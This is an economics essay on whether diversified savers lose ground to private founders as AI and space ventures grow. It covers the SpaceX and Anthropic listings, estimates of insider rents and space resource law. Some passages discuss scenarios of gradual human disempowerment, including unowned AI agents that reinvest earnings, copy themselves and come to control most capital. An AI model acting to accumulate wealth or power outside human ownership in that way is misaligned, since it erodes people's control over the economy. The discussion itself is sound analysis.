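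Pension funds and index funds complicate this argument, because they let a company raise billions from small savers by dealing with a handful of fund managers. The benefit of listing therefore depends on how much ordinary savers own together, however little each one owns. Share ownership in the United States is already extremely unequal, yet large companies still list. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has done so, according to the newsletter *One IPO achieved, two flame outs likely*. Wealth would have to become far more concentrated before ordinary savers' money stopped being attractive to companies.

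AI might also make listing cheaper by preparing accounts and legal documents, and Trammell and Patel accept that it could make small savings easier to pool. In their view, the outcome depends on whether financial technology improves fast enough to offset the trends that favour private investors. They doubt that the gap in returns between rich and poor will close entirely. That seems reasonable, but their argument does not show that the gap will widen.

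### Ventures that need no outside money

A venture that earns 10% a year on its capital and reinvests all its profits takes more than 70 years to grow from $1 million to $1 billion. If it needs $1 billion to reach its full size, its founder has a strong reason to look for investors. If it earns 100% a year, it gets there in about ten years without them. The most profitable ventures, which a diversified holder would most like to own, can therefore most easily grow without selling shares to outsiders.

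High profits alone do not explain why a founder would refuse investors. If the venture can immediately invest another $1 million at a return of 100% a year, the founder gains by selling shares at a fair price. But a founder whose business is already doubling every year can turn down a low offer from outsiders who do not understand the technology, or refuse to sell in order to keep control, while a founder with meagre profits often has to accept. Outside money also becomes more valuable if a rival might reach the same site first, because ten years of reinvesting profits could then be too slow.

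Automation makes some ventures much cheaper to start. A software company that once needed fifty engineers might need only a few subscriptions to AI services, which its founder could pay for out of the first month's sales. Building the most advanced AI is still expensive. The Information reported that OpenAI was trying to raise $100 billion, far more than a young company could save from its profits. Rockets and lunar mines also require large investments before they earn anything. So the ventures most likely to avoid outside investors are those that use powerful AI for work that needs little equipment, at least until their profits can pay for the equipment too.

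### AI agents that reinvest their own earnings

An AI agent could be a self-financing venture. For example, an agent might rent computing power for $100,000 a year, sell its services for $110,000, and spend the difference on more computing power. If every additional dollar earned the same return, its business would grow by 10% a year and be about 117 times as large after fifty years. With a 1% return, it would be only about 1.6 times as large.

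The margin may be thin. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that competition may push the wages of AI systems down to the cost of running them, because it is easy to make more computer chips. The systems would then have nothing to save, and human income from capital would be much larger than theirs. David Duvenaud replied that, by the same argument, companies could never grow, since competition also pushes their revenue towards their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size. A reply in the thread conceded that AI wages would probably stay a little above running costs. In the example above, the outcome depends heavily on whether "a little" means 1% or 10%.

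Most such agents would have an owner. Software cannot hold property in its own name under present law, so its earnings normally belong to the person or company that runs it. Davidson sees no reason why competition would change this, because a person can let an AI system make as much money as possible without supervising it and still own the proceeds. But he also considers companies run entirely by AI systems that could legally own property and lobby governments. He would want a human to be the ultimate owner unless there were strong evidence that the systems were aligned. Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic in *Dos Capital*. He expects the best returns to go to AI systems instructed to seek them, and concludes that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will end up controlling all of it.

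An agent without an owner would be even harder for a diversified holder to invest in than a secretive human founder. Founders eventually spend some of their money, pay taxes and die, and their heirs often sell. The agent has no heirs and has issued no shares. Its share of total wealth can grow even if it claims nothing for free and earns only the market return. By the formula in the previous section, if ρ is zero, the average owner spends 4% a year and the agent spends nothing beyond its business costs, the agent's share grows by 4% a year. After fifty years, that share is more than seven times as large.

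*If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a milder case in which every agent works for a human investor. The agents reinvest all their profits and can copy themselves whenever they need more managers, so no company becomes too large to run well. The fastest-growing company outbids its competitors or merges with them until it owns everything. Every dollar invested earns a return, but investors whose agents got lucky early end up owning vastly more. The AI companies also have a head start because they have the best systems first.

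A diversified shareholder would keep a stake in such a conglomerate if it paid fair prices for its acquisitions, either in its own shares or in cash that the shareholder could use to buy those shares. The essay does not discuss whether governments would allow the mergers. A commenter doubted that small shareholders could keep what they had, because the largest owners could influence the law, charge monopoly prices or use force.

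### Founders who have not arrived yet

Investors can try to buy into an existing venture, but not into one whose founders are still children. This limit is the central problem in *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012).

Today's investors would like to protect themselves against displacement by buying a small part of whatever those future founders will invent. The founders might also benefit, since each could exchange part of a small chance of becoming extremely rich for a smaller but certain payment. But a future founder who is five years old, or not yet born, cannot sign a contract, and parents cannot sell part of a child's future company. This market would be missing even if investors understood every technology perfectly, listing were free and the law let everyone buy private shares.

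Investors have to use substitutes, the best known of which are growth stocks, the shares of companies whose value depends mostly on future opportunities. Owners of these stocks lose less when a wave of innovation arrives, because some of the new inventions belong to the companies they own. Investors therefore pay more for growth stocks and accept lower returns on average. To estimate how much of the risk remains, Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas compared the consumption of households from different generations. If people could fully insure one another against innovation, a surge of inventions would not make the generation that produces them richer at the expense of older ones.

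Automation could partly fill this gap. A company can sell shares in machine inventors it plans to build, just as a shipyard can sell a ship before construction starts. If the AI systems of today's listed companies make most future inventions, diversified shareholders already own part of those inventions, but they have no such claim on inventions made by the systems of a company founded in 2045.

### AI stocks as partial insurance

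Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) applies this argument to a sudden leap in AI. Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents wrote almost all of the paper. In the model, a typical household trades public shares and so determines their prices. A group of AI owners holds restricted equity, meaning stakes that the public cannot buy, such as founders' shares.

A "singularity" has a small probability of occurring each year. It raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share, so the household's consumption falls by a quarter (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). AI stocks pay 15% of all public dividends before the singularity and 32% afterwards. Total dividends also grow by half, so AI stocks' dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level and other stocks' dividends to 1.2 times.

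With the paper's assumed risk aversion (γ = 4), an extra dollar is worth about 3.16 times as much (0.75^(−4)) to the household after this fall. AI stocks pay most when the household most needs the money, so the household bids up their prices in advance. The table gives the resulting price-dividend ratios (share prices divided by yearly dividends).

| Yearly risk of a singularity | AI stocks | Other stocks |
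|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

At a yearly risk of 1%, AI stocks are twice as expensive as other stocks relative to their dividends. If the singularity also has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the price-dividend ratios fall to 20.5 for AI stocks and 12.0 for other stocks, because households might not be alive to use the dividends.

These results depend heavily on the chosen numbers. In another of the paper's examples, a singularity multiplies total consumption by ten and cuts the household's share to a twentieth of its former level. AI stocks are then such valuable insurance that the formula gives them no finite price. As evidence for the basic mechanism, the paper notes that the NASDAQ index, which contains many AI companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. It acknowledges that faster earnings growth explains part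 of the difference, so the comparison cannot show that investors are buying insurance.

The model's treatment of restricted equity is a bigger problem for a diversified holder. The dividends of AI stocks and other stocks together equal all consumption in the economy, so founders' shares have no income left to pay out. The model assumes the fall in the household's share of consumption and does not derive it from anything the AI owners hold. According to the paper, the fall mainly represents lost wages. Someone who received 1% of all public dividends and had no job would still receive 1% of total consumption after the singularity, and would be 50% richer. The model therefore explains why workers might want to own AI stocks, but does not show that index investors lose ground to the owners of private companies.

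Chen wrote a specification of about a page and a half and a set of automated tests, and a group of AI agents then repeatedly improved and checked the paper. Chen picked the best of five drafts and corrected a handful of errors by hand. According to the preface, Proposition 3, one of the main results, is incorrect as written. The proposition states that a sufficiently risk-averse household will block AI development if it cannot insure itself, even when development would increase total consumption and the household is more likely to gain than to lose. Chen's specification should have left the risk of extinction out of this part of the model, and the proposition holds without it. The testing agents missed the mistake. It doesn't affect the price-dividend ratios, which come from an earlier part of the paper.

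### Whether barred access favours AI systems

The comments on Davidson's post discuss who gains when most people cannot buy shares in the most valuable new companies. Davidson was responding to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that humans could lose their influence even without a deliberate takeover by AI. He doubted the paper's economic argument because humans would still own capital and could have AI systems invest it for them. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper, replied that it is hard to own a piece of everything while technology is transforming the economy. He cited *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which considers whether landed aristocrats could have kept their position by selling or mortgaging their estates and investing in industry. Davidson answered that his argument did not depend on index funds, since AI systems could seek out investments for people,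 as venture capitalists do today.

Duvenaud, a computer science professor at the University of Toronto and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out in an 80,000 Hours interview about the paper that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. He suggested that this was mostly an unintended result of consumer protection and of rules that discourage companies from going public. An ordinary saver could therefore miss out even if every AI system was perfectly aligned.

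Another commenter asked why this would help AI systems against humans, since a human can become an accredited investor much more easily than an AI system can. Duvenaud agreed that the law would probably exclude most AI systems too. But he said a few might have access because they belonged to a successful new company, and these could copy themselves and quickly build on their advantage. The commenter still did not see why these systems would grow faster than humans who had the same access and used AI advisers. According to the last comment in the exchange, the restrictions favour humans who may legally invest and have AI help, at the expense of other humans and other AI systems.

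That conclusion is right about current law, which sorts buyers mainly by wealth. It is less convincing for an AI system that acts as a founder, because securities law governs who may buy shares from others and does not stop founders from keeping their own. If such a system funds its growth from its earnings, it does not have to qualify as an investor.

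## How much value has been created outside public markets

When founders keep a venture closed, people who own only listed shares lose much only if the venture is valuable. Nobody records what every private company is worth, so economists have to infer it from share prices, patents and the prices that private investors pay. SpaceX and Anthropic got public prices when they listed in 2026, after years as private companies.

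Trammell and Patel report that private firms own a growing share of American corporate capital. Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026) found in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality* that investment in American private deals of all kinds grew from 1.5% of the country's output in 2004 to 3.8% in 2022. Startups raised $22–42 billion a year in the 2000s and $100–168 billion a year in the second half of the 2010s. These figures count only the money invested, so they don't show how much more than that the companies turned out to be worth.

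### How inventors and shareholders divide a new idea

Suppose an idea needs $10 million of equipment and will then be worth $14 million. The person who had the idea and the company that builds it have to split the net value of $4 million. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2013), in *Winners and Losers*, estimated that inventors keep 77% of the net value, or $3.1 million in this example, and that shareholders of listed companies get the remaining 23%. Their "inventors" include founders, early employees, executives, venture capitalists and anyone else who shares in the gain without owning publicly traded securities.

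Nobody directly observes how the gains from innovation are divided between inventors and shareholders. Kogan and colleagues built a model economy with 21 parameters and chose the values that best matched American data on consumption, investment and share prices. Their estimate of the inventors' fraction depends mainly on the average return of the whole stock market and on the value premium, the extra return that cheap shares have earned over growth stocks. In the model, innovation poses a greater risk to shareholders if inventors keep more of the gain, and this changes the returns shareholders demand on different shares.

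The estimate has a standard error of 39 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to more than 100%. When Kogan and colleagues capped the inventors' fraction at 30%, the model matched the data almost as well, but only with a risk aversion (γ) of 83, up from an already extreme 57. When they set the fraction to zero, the model produced a value premium of 3.4% a year, about half the actual figure. These results suggest that shareholders do not get everything, but it is hard to tell from them whether inventors get 25% or 70%.

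*Online Appendix to Winners and Losers* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018) acknowledges that its estimate is hard to check because of the lack of data on private firms' valuations. It offers indirect support, such as the case of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. In 1994, fund managers who controlled 30% of the shares voted down a generous pay package for the chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He and his brother left with several senior executives, started a rival agency and soon took over several of their former agency's most important accounts.

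### Valuing private companies' patents

Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist (2026), in *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality*, take a more direct approach based on patents, which both private and listed companies obtain. They define innovation rents as the value of a year's new patents minus that year's spending on research and development.

Researchers infer the value of a listed company's patent from the company's share price. Suppose a company worth $10 billion gains 0.1%, or $10 million, more than the market when the patent office grants its application. If investors had thought the application had a 50% chance of success, the share price already included half of the patent's value, so the patent is worth $20 million.

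A private company has no share price, so Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist impute the value of its patents. They estimate how the value of listed companies' patents varies with features such as the number of later patents that cite them, the number of independent claims, and the range of technologies they draw on or influence. The estimates allow for the year and the field of technology, and use a moving ten-year window because investors may come to value some features more or less. They then assign each private company's patent the expected value of a listed company's patent with the same features.

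By this measure, private firms produced 16.5% of innovation rents in 1979 and 38.9% in 2015. Their share fell from 23.5% in 1975 to 11.9% in 1985, jumped to 38.3% by 1995 and then stayed between about 32% and 40%. Private firms obtained around 30% of patents throughout, but their patents became more valuable as young firms backed by venture capital moved into more lucrative technologies. Most of the rise in the private share came before 2000, when Trammell and Patel's series on corporate capital begins, so the two sets of figures describe different developments.

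The imputation might overvalue private patents, because a startup without factories or a sales force may earn less from an invention than a large company would. In tests, imputed values were close to actual ones on average, but actual values exist only for patents that listed companies own. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist also estimate private companies' research spending by subtracting the spending that listed companies publish from a government estimate for all companies, so any error in either total affects their estimate of private firms' rents.

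### Exclusive access and the top 1%

According to surveys of American households, the richest 5% own more than 80% of the equity in private businesses. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist used a model of saving and investment to estimate how much this exclusive access to private businesses has contributed to inequality. In the main version of the model, only the richest 1% receive private firms' rents, each in proportion to their wealth. If after-tax rents equal 1% of all wealth each year, which is about the level since the 1990s, and the richest 1% own 30% of all wealth, the rents add 3.3 percentage points to the annual growth of that group's wealth.

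The model starts from the actual distribution of wealth in 1979, when the top 1% owned 23.2%. By 2015 they owned 35.8%, a rise of 12.6 percentage points. The table shows how much their share rises in the model under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Rise in the top 1% share, 1979–2015 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the top 1% receive private rents | 8.8 |
| The rest of the top 10% also receive some | 6.4 |
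| Private patents are worth 30% less than imputed | 6.9 |
| Private patents are worth 20% less, and private research spending keeps pace with that of listed firms | 6.5 |
| Everyone earns the same return | 1.0 |

Exclusive access therefore accounts for between half and about two-thirds of the actual rise. In another version, anyone with more than $1 million could invest, as under the accredited-investor rule. Because inflation pushes more and more people over that threshold, the top share rose by only 4.3 points. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist conclude that the rule is not the main barrier. This fits the earlier point that changing the law would not make unwilling founders sell.

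The model assumes, but does not test, that rich people receive private rents in proportion to their wealth. Gârleanu and Panageas find that the richest Americans hardly outperform the index, so an extra three percentage points of return seems unlikely. Both results could hold if most private rents go to people who become rich by founding a company, and little goes to those who were already rich. In either case, a diversified holder becomes poorer relative to the people who receive the rents.

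### A rough upper estimate of the insider rent rate

Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist do not calculate the insider rent rate, ρ, but multiplying two of their figures gives a rough upper estimate. Innovation rents of all firms have added about 2 percentage points a year to American wealth since 1975:

ρ in 1979: 2% × 0.165 = 0.33%

ρ in 2015: 2% × 0.389 = 0.78%

A holder who spends at the average rate would keep 85% of their initial share of wealth after fifty years at the first rate and 68% at the second. Total rents were above their long-run average in some years when the private share was high, so ρ may at times have exceeded 1%.

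These figures probably overstate what the owners of private firms receive for nothing. They include every dollar of private rents as a loss to holders of listed shares, although listed companies own stakes in some private firms. They also include outside investors' gains as if they were free, although a venture capitalist who pays a fair price for a risky stake has given something up in return.

On the other hand, the calculation leaves out unpatented inventions. It also leaves out what insiders keep in listed companies, since share prices reflect only a patent's value to shareholders. By the same calculation, listed firms' rents came to about 1.2% of wealth in 2015. If shareholders received 70% of these firms' total rents and insiders took the rest, ρ would be about half a point higher. If shareholders received only a quarter, as in Kogan and colleagues' central estimate, ρ would be more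 than four times as high. All innovation rents would then be roughly 6% of wealth a year, about three times what Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist calculate from a standard growth model. A ρ of 1%, plus or minus half a point, seems more plausible.

### A tax break for investing in startups

Correlations between private finance and inequality may have many causes, so Gocmen and colleagues studied a change in American tax law. Investors who hold shares in certain small companies for at least five years can exclude part of the gain from federal tax. Before 2009, half of the gain was exempt and the other half was taxed at 28%, so investors paid 14% overall, barely less than the 15% on other long-term gains. Congress raised the exempt part to 75% in 2009 and to 100% in 2010.

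Gocmen and colleagues followed 14,224 private companies that existed at the end of 2008. Some qualified for the tax break, while others had the wrong legal form, were in an excluded industry or had already raised more than $50 million. After the change, qualifying companies became 2.7 percentage points more likely than the others to raise money from a rich individual in a given year, from a base of 4.3%. They also became 5.2 points more likely to remain active private companies; the rate for companies that did not qualify was 92.3%. Some of this second increase may come from companies that would otherwise have failed or been bought, rather than gone public.

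Gocmen and colleagues then used the commercial database PitchBook to estimate what investors earned. The startup investments that rich individuals had made since 2004 were worth $327 billion by the end of 2022, almost twice what the same money would have been worth in the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. To measure the effect on inequality, they assigned the gains to households in a national survey and on the Forbes list, scaled the gains to match tax records, and compared the result with what the same people would have had if they had earned the Nasdaq-100's return. The extra gains account for 26% of the growth in the top 0.5%'s share of wealth between 2010 and 2022.

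The tax change is good evidence that private money helps companies stay private, but the 26% comes from the simulation and is less certain. PitchBook records a company's valuation only when the company raises money, which successful companies do more often. Gocmen and colleagues correct for this and estimate the missing valuations statistically. When they used the tax change to estimate the effect on incomes, the gap between the top 0.5% and everyone else in a state widened by only 1% of its earlier size. This estimate is narrower because it covers only the effect of the tax break, which explains only about 12% of the growth in rich individuals' startup investments.

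### Returns on private business and private equity

Private companies produce a great deal of value, but in *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, Tobias Moskowitz and Annette Vissing-Jørgensen (2002) found that American private businesses as a group had returned no more than public shares. Their owners also took much more risk, because a typical owner had a large part of the family's wealth in a single firm.

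That result weakens the case for a high ρ, but later data are less clear. Gocmen and colleagues applied the same method to 2004–2022 and found higher returns on private business than on public shares. The method also relies on a household survey that leaves out everyone on the Forbes list, including the founders who gained most.

Average returns are also a poor guide to the typical investor's returns. In Gocmen and colleagues' data, the median rich individual earned close to nothing on startups in a typical year. The bottom fifth consistently lost money, while investors near the top often more than doubled theirs. Startups also carried more market risk than public stocks. If the stock market fell by 10%, rich individuals' startup investments tended to fall by about 14% and those of all American investors by about 16%.

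After allowing for this risk, Gocmen and colleagues still find a gain of about 8% a month. That return would multiply an investor's money by roughly two and a half every year, which is hard to reconcile with a portfolio that was worth only twice as much as an index fund after two decades. The finding that there was a gain is more believable than the estimate of how large it was.

Most savers would have to invest through a fund and pay its fees. Rich individuals mostly bought their startup stakes directly, so their returns are a poor guide to what savers would earn through a fund. Kogan and colleagues cite Korteweg and Nagel, who found that venture capital firms add considerable value to startups but that investors in their funds receive essentially none of it.

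ρ can be large even when outside investors earn poor returns, because a founder who sells at full value keeps the rent, and a fund manager can take any remaining gain in fees. Opening private markets to small savers would then do little for their share of total wealth, because they would still be buying after someone else had received the gain.

### SpaceX's listing

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, and the company stayed private for 24 years while it built reusable rockets and the Starlink satellite internet service. It later took over xAI, Musk's AI company, and planned to build data centres in orbit, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The combined business lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.7 billion.

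SpaceX listed on Nasdaq in June 2026. It sold shares at $135 each and raised $75 billion, or $85.7 billion including extra shares the banks had the option to sell, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, so the public bought only 4–5% of it. The shares closed 19% higher on the first day.

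Musk remains by far the largest owner of SpaceX. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put his stake at about 42% of the equity in April, worth over $700 billion at the offer price. The May filing suggests a somewhat larger stake. According to investingLive (2026), it gave Musk 12.3% of the ordinary Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. He therefore had 85.1% of the votes, which is possible only if he held about half of all shares. SpaceX warned buyers in its prospectus that Musk could decide any matter needing shareholder approval, including board elections.

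The prospectus also states a mission to "make life multiplanetary" (Fortune, 2026), and the board granted Musk a billion restricted shares on the condition that the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and a million people live permanently on Mars. If SpaceX does claim valuable sites or orbits, its public shareholders will share in the gain, because they bought before the claim. But most will own a smaller share of SpaceX than of other companies. Someone with 1% of the shares that the public can buy in every listed company would own less than 0.05% of SpaceX just after the listing. That would rise to 0.5–0.6% if every owner except Musk eventually sold to the public.

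### When index funds could buy

Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Closes Up 19%* (2026) reports that index publishers disagreed about how soon to add SpaceX. FTSE Russell had changed its rules in May to let very large newcomers join after five trading days, and added SpaceX to its main American indexes after the market closed on 26 June. MSCI, whose indexes many international funds follow, added it on 29 June. Nasdaq had also sped up entry to the Nasdaq-100, letting a newcomer join after 15 trading days if it ranks among the 40 largest companies.

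S&P Dow Jones Indices refused to change its rules for the S&P 500, which require four consecutive quarters of profit and a longer trading history. SpaceX had just lost $4.3 billion in a single quarter. This decision affects most savers. The three largest funds that track the S&P 500 manage $3.2 trillion, compared with about $600 billion in the largest Nasdaq-100 funds, according to Business Standard's *SpaceX IPO sparks debate over index rules as AI giants reshape markets*. Someone who invests only in an S&P 500 fund therefore does not own the whole market and may own no SpaceX shares for years.

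A fund that waits to buy newly listed shares may pay less than one that buys on the fifth day, although it misses the gain if the price keeps rising. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the financial company Truist of 32 of the biggest listings ever. More than half of the shares fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year of trading.

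### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public much sooner after its founding than SpaceX did. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, and it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company sold 956 million shares at $83 each and its founders sold another 23 million. These sales and a $26 billion private sale to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia totaled more than $107 billion.

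At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including those it had promised to employees and others. Public investors bought between 5% and 7% of the company. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The seven founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

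Public shareholders have little control here too. The Tech Portal reports that the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Most earlier investors must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders and large holders up to a year. Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, around 10 December.

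Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic had two very large listed owners, Amazon and Google. Each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and together they owned at least 13% of the company. Anyone with an ordinary index fund therefore already owned a small part of Anthropic through them, and gained as its value rose.

OpenAI is still private. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI may list as early as 2027 and was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in its latest private funding round. Index investors have only an indirect stake in OpenAI, mainly through Microsoft.

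### What index holders missed

The two listings allow a rough estimate of how much value was created before ordinary savers could buy shares. The table takes each company's value at the offer price and subtracts the new money raised in the listing, a minimum estimate of earlier investment, and the value of stakes held by listed companies.

| Billions of dollars | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
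| Value at the offer price | 1,770 | 1,500 |
| New money from the listing | −75 | −105 |
| Earlier investors' money (rough minimum) | −41 | −132 |
| Stakes of listed companies | −89 | −200 |
| Value that index holders missed | 1,565 | 1,063 |

For SpaceX, the earlier money is its accumulated losses of $41 billion, which somebody had to finance. For Anthropic, it is the cash the company held in September, most of which must have come from investors because operating profits had been small. Alphabet, Google's parent company, led a $900 million investment in SpaceX in 2015 and is still a significant owner, according to Stocktwits' *SpaceX IPO Takes Off*. The 5% stake used in the table is an assumption. Each additional percentage point would reduce the missed value by about $18 billion, so the exact stake matters little.

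The total is about $2.6 trillion. If American households hold roughly $180 trillion in wealth, this would reduce an index holder's share of that wealth by about 1.5%, for example from 1% to 0.985%. Even if all of this value had arisen in the past five years, the loss would be about 0.3% a year. If ρ is 1%, two companies would then account for roughly a third of it.

The estimate overstates what savers could have gained by investing earlier. Nobody in 2002 could have bought only the private companies that would succeed, and a fund that bought a piece of every startup would also have paid for the thousands that failed. Some of the $2.6 trillion is a reward to early investors for taking that risk rather than rent.

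Faster entry into indexes would have recovered very little of the value that had already gone to founders, employees and private investors. Investors who bought at the offer price gained about $14 billion on each company by the end of the first day of trading. Even if index funds had received every share in both offerings, their combined gain of $28 billion would have been about 1% of that earlier value.

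## How an unowned resource becomes property and then an investment

A patch of ice on the Moon has no owner, unlike SpaceX and Anthropic, which had owners while they were private, though most savers were not among them. Before anyone can buy a share in the ice, somebody has to find it, take control of it, persuade a government to respect that control, and put the claim into a company that sells shares. The claim usually becomes more valuable along the way, and the gain goes to whoever holds it at the time.

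### From a discovery to a listed share

Suppose a crater on the Moon might contain ice worth $10 billion. The table follows a claim to this ice through six steps, with an invented probability at each step that the claimant will eventually get the $10 billion. Ignoring costs, the claim's value is that probability multiplied by $10 billion.

| Step | Who can take part | Odds afterwards | Value of the claim |
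|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Anyone with a probe or its data | 10% | $1 billion |
| Physical control | Anyone who can land equipment | 30% | $3 billion |
| Legal recognition | Claimants whose government has a suitable law | 60% | $6 billion |
| Transfer to a company | Whoever the claimant chooses | 60% | $6 billion |
| Outside finance | Mostly institutions and rich individuals | 80% | $8 billion |
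| Listing | Anyone who can buy shares | 80% | $8 billion |

Governments have made most of the discoveries so far. Their spacecraft mapped the Moon and they published the maps, so nobody holds the first $1 billion yet. A company that keeps its own survey secret has a head start, but it cannot stop rivals from doing their own surveys.

Physical control is the first step that shuts other people out. It requires a lander, so only a few governments and companies can take it. Legal recognition then adds another $3 billion in value, even if nobody touches the ice, because customers, lenders and courts will treat the claimant as the owner. Only governments can grant this recognition, and they can charge for it or give it away.

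Moving the claim into a company divides it into shares without improving the odds. Investors who pay for mining equipment may receive part of the rise in value from $6 billion to $8 billion, while the original claimant keeps most of the first $6 billion. A saver who buys shares when the company lists pays a price based on $8 billion and gets none of the earlier gain.

A company can also list first and make its claim later, so that its public shareholders own part of the claim from the beginning. Like the early buyers in Gârleanu and Panageas's model, they gain if the claim turns out to be worth more than they expected when they bought.

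### First possession and its alternatives

Under the rule of first possession, an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes control of it first. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) traces the rule to the Roman jurist Gaius, who thought that natural reason gives an ownerless thing to its first taker. The rule is easy to administer, because no official has to value the thing or choose between applicants, and it gives the new owner a reason to look after the thing.

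Fagan would apply the rule to AI programs that run on rented servers and have no traceable owner. The first party to get decrypted access to a program and take custody of it would become its owner. If claiming the program cost more than it was worth, a government or charity could add a bounty. AI agents without owners, like the self-financing ones described earlier, would then themselves be unowned resources that people could race to claim.

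The law also has to define control. A hunter who sees a wild animal does not own it until he catches it. American oil law has a similar rule of capture, under which landowners own whatever oil comes up their wells, even if some of it flowed in from under a neighbour's land. A mining claim gives more control, since a prospector who finds minerals and marks out the ground can get an exclusive right to the deposit before digging most of it up. *Resource extraction in outer space* suggests that both the right of capture and the American mining law of 1872 could influence the rules for space. Both can tempt rivals into an expensive race, either to extract fastest under capture or to arrive first under a mining claim.

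The two rules would have the same effect on a very small asteroid, because anyone who enclosed the whole asteroid in a bag would capture all its minerals and leave nothing for a rival to claim. In 2023, NASA hired TransAstra to build an inflatable bag that could enclose an object in space.

A government can also choose the owner. If it gives a licence to the applicant with the best plan, that applicant receives the whole gain unless the government charges a fee. In an auction, the bidders push up the price. If several of them think a site is worth $10 billion, the winner might pay $9 billion, leaving $1 billion of economic rent for the winner's owners. Auctions therefore lower the insider rent rate, ρ. But the seller needs the authority to sell, which no government has on the Moon.

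Under common ownership, everyone owns the resource together, and nobody can permanently acquire a piece of it. A shared authority might let people use it for a limited time or in return for a payment. *The Transformative Value of Liberating Mars* (Haqq-Misra, 2015) proposed a much stricter arrangement that would reserve Mars for its settlers. They would give up their citizenship on Earth, and nobody on Earth could own Martian land or trade with Mars. Equipment that a company brought there would also become Martian property, so if SpaceX founded the first settlement, its shareholders would own none of it.

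### What space law lets a claimant own

The main law here is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China, Russia and more than a hundred other countries have joined. Article II forbids any nation to appropriate outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means".

Some entrepreneurs have made the weak argument that private people are free to claim land because the ban mentions only nations. The treaty makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space, and a private title to lunar land would be worth little unless a government enforced it. A government that did so would be treating part of the Moon as its own territory, which the ban forbids.

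Ownership of extracted material is more controversial. Supporters of space mining compare it to fishing, because no country owns the high seas but people can own the fish they catch there. The legal scholar Su argues that the ban on appropriation exists to prevent conflicts over territory and does not cover the extraction of minerals and other non-living resources. But he would prohibit property claims over resources still in the ground, and would manage competing projects by giving them priority at particular stages of their work.

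Title IV of the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 allows American citizens and companies to possess, own, transport, use and sell resources they obtain from asteroids or other places in space, subject to the country's international obligations. The act also states that the United States is not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. This is a rule of capture, under which a company that digs up ten tonnes of ice from a crater owns the ice but not the crater, and pays nobody for the ice.

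Luxembourg followed in 2017 with a law declaring that people can own space resources. A company needs a minister's permission for each mission and must have its registered office in Luxembourg, but its shareholders can come from anywhere. The company cannot transfer the permission, so an outsider who wants a part of the project has to invest in the company. The law excludes orbital positions and radio frequencies. The United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed laws on space resources.

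The Moon Agreement of 1979 takes a less commercial approach. Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind and prevents any government, company or person from owning resources "in place" (Marboe, 2016, *The Views of State Parties to the Moon Agreement*). This wording might still allow ownership after extraction. Fewer than twenty countries are parties to the agreement, and the United States, China and Russia are not among them.

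A miner's title under national law is uncertain abroad. An American court would protect an American company's ice, but a court in a country that considers the extraction illegal might not. Space Renaissance International, a group that favours commercial settlement of space, therefore asks in its *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) for an international statement that extraction is not appropriation, arguing that investors need this certainty before they commit their money. In the example above, such a statement could raise the value of a claim by billions of dollars, and the gain would go to the people who already held it.

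### The peaks of eternal light

A claimant who cannot own a site may still be able to keep others away from it. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016) gives the example of ridges and crater rims near the Moon's poles that are almost never in shadow. The Moon's axis tilts by only 1.5 degrees, compared with 23.5 degrees for the Earth, so the Sun stays close to the horizon at the poles all year and high ground can catch its light almost continuously.

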